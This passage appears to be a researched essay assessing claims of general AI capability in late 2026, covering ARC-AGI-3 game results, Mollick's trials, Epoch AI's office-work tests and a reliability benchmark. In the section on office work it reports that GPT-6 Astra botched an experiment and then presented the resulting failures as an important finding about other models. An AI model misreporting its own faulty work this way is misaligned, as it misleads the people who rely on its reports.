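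Results from late 2026 made this argument much stronger. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 a real jump, both in solving unfamiliar environments and in learning to do so efficiently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

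At Astra's launch in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman was predicting how people would come to see the moment, not reporting that the model had passed a test for AGI. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied, according to Huxiu, that the term had become more of a concept about the company's mission.

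Ethan Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 cover more kinds of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts a system as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, although he could find no public instructions for this. The model worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick by studying the software of two existing apps for the keyboard, and it produced six working games at the first attempt.

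The model also planned a business after screening 22 ideas and reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. When he asked for a website about a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

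These trials are good evidence of breadth, and the keyboard is a convincing example of adapting to something unfamiliar. But Mollick chose the tasks, tried most of them only once and judged most of the results himself, so the trials can't show how often the model would succeed.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's reliance on neural networks, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model was a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it wrote down explicit rules for the games it played, since he had argued for years that AI needed such symbolic models of the world. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is. He didn't regard success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He called this view very tentative because OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system works.

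### What later results overtook

Togelius and colleagues made several separate claims, and the results of late 2026 affect them differently.

| Claim in early 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen | Wrong for turn-based puzzle games, open for most commercial games |
| Language models need custom software for each game | Wrong for the same puzzle games |
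| Language models can't build up knowledge over a long interaction | Wrong within a game if the harness keeps their reasoning, largely true from one game to the next |
| Small changes can ruin the play of agents trained on one game | Still true |
| No system is close to learning any top-100 game in human playing time | Still true as far as anyone has shown |

The first claim was accurate at the time. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* reports Togelius as saying that all the language models failed a long-running game benchmark after it was updated for them. In March, the best language model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The claim became outdated within about six months, so a statement about what "AI" can't do needs a date and the names of the models tested.

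The third claim is still partly right because a model that adapts in context doesn't change its weights. Huxiu notes that the notation Astra invents is thrown away after use, so Astra can't build on it in later tasks. A person who finishes one puzzle game starts the next with more practice. A harness could save notes from one game for the next, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure whether this would help.

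Nobody appears to have run the top-100 test. Calling it "not even seriously attempted" was perhaps a little harsh, since Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 and the model in *NitroGen* were already attempts to play many commercial games. But their developers trained both extensively on other games and tested them on particular tasks rather than on learning whole games as quickly as a person would.

### Programming as a well-behaved game

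In early 2026, language models were good at programming but poor at unfamiliar games. Togelius and colleagues explain this by treating programming as a kind of game with clear rules, a definite goal and immediate feedback from running the code. Smith, in *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*, reports that Togelius calls coding a "well-behaved game". Models have also trained on enormous amounts of code. On this account, a model's skill at programming is little evidence that it will be good at tasks with vague goals and slow feedback.

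Mathematics is similarly well suited to training because proof checkers such as Lean can verify formal proofs automatically. A developer can let a model attempt many problems and train it on the attempts that succeed. After OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system behind them might be a step towards AGI or might not transfer beyond subjects where answers can be checked this way. OpenAI had said too little about its methods and failure rate for outsiders to tell.

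The argument about programming is hard to reconcile with the claim in NYU Tandon's summary that an AI which can't handle a new video game, a controlled and simplified environment, is unlikely to cope with the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved longstanding open problems in mathematics when it scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The low score was partly due to the harness, but even with better settings the model did worse on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Its mathematical results show that a model can do poorly at new games and still succeed at some harder work.

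The reasoning fails because it assumes that the same tasks are hard for machines and people. Most people would find it much easier to learn a simple video game than to prove a new theorem, so someone who couldn't learn the game would probably struggle with the theorem too. For language models, the theorem can be easier. Skill can also be uneven within the well-behaved subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's capabilities index but scored 164 on the software engineering part, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

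### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, most of which no program can grade. Its first results, published in October, covered six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff marked the output against the requirements they would set for a colleague. The two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

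A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because the missing 35% may contain the hardest parts. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. In general, the models being evaluated did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

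In November, Epoch reported results for six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. Similarly, the model could improve Mollick's website but couldn't detect that it needed improving.

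These results support Togelius and colleagues' distinction between well-behaved tasks and the rest. They also show that success at unfamiliar games poorly predicts success at office work. GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 before Epoch published its October results, but it completed none of the 11 tasks to an acceptable standard. This gap is less surprising given that ARC-AGI-3's games never involve chance and always have a fixed goal. Players have to discover the rules, but after that the games are as well behaved as programming.

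The finding that no model passed any task is slightly less striking than it seems. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models master, models will always do badly on the rest. The tasks also come from one small organisation.

A capable person from another profession would probably fail many of these tasks at first too. The employee standard measures expertise, which OpenAI's definition requires, but Chollet's definition depends on how quickly a system acquires it. A useful follow-up study would give models the same training and corrections as a new employee and test whether they needed fewer corrections on the next task.

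### Reliability on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides some evidence on Marcus's question about robustness, though it tested single questions instead of games. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

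The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right if the researchers pick four of its six answers to each question in a group. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance for that question is

(ways to choose 4 of the c right answers) / (ways to choose 4 of all 6 answers)

If five of the six answers to a question are right, the chance for that question is 5/15, or one-third. The group's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a group scores only 33% for that group.

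| Model | Single answers right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The models rarely lacked the skill completely. All but a few answered at least one question correctly in almost every group, and when one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a group, it usually missed only one of the four questions. Models could therefore answer one question correctly and miss a very similar one, which is a failure of very near transfer, although some of the mistakes came from answering the same question differently on different attempts.

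About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the standard solution to a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Earlier models made the same kind of mistake in ARC-AGI-3 when they treated new games as Breakout or Tetris.

The study doesn't show that people are more reliable. On the 136 original questions, people were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. If a person had that success rate on every answer and made mistakes independently, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be about 21%. Real mistakes aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be higher, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test people repeatedly or on the variants. They also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had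 got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on everyday questions.

Models did worst on questions about pictures, the type people did best on. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People therefore can't safely judge how well a model will do a task from how easy they find it, which is another reason to distrust predictions about other work based on a model's results in games.

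Reliability matters most in long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% rate.

### What a claim of generality should state

A sound claim should first identify the held-out tasks and explain how they differ from the training tasks. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) is a good example. A language model receives a game's rules and produces a small neural network to play new levels of that game. The paper describes this as generalisation within a game and leaves games with undisclosed rules to future work. Its main results come from 20 unpublished games, which the designer sorted by difficulty before seeing any results. A claim about "new games" in general would need tests on several kinds of game, including some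 with chance, opponents and time pressure.

Prior exposure includes training on similar tasks as well as on the test itself. The same paper reports results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games separately because models may have already seen them. It also acknowledges that the unpublished games use familiar ideas such as finding a path. Developers of commercial models could disclose whether they trained on imitations of a benchmark. If they don't, anyone claiming general capability from the benchmark should state that this is unknown.

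Both sides of a comparison also have to use the same harness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's provider-adapter score on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the standard harness. When both use the standard harness, the improvement is smaller but still large. A claim should also specify the model's settings. In Kelly and colleagues' study, reducing GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort lowered its strictest score from 92.4% to 74.3%.

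Reported cost and time should cover the whole attempt, including failed runs and human help. Mollick gave the model several rounds of feedback on his literature website, so the final version isn't evidence that the model could have produced it alone. Claims about games should include how many actions the player took, how long it could think, and whether the game paused while it thought. If people can rely on a system only when it succeeds nearly every time, the claim should also include its success rate over repeated attempts.

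For GPT-6 Astra, such a claim might be that the model can work out the rules and goals of unpublished, turn-based puzzle games in about as few actions as human testers need. The claim would also include the test conditions: an unknown amount of earlier practice on similar puzzles, a harness that kept the model's reasoning between moves, and a cost of about $340 per game with no fixed limit on thinking time. It would take a separate test to show that the model could learn a new commercial game as quickly as a person.
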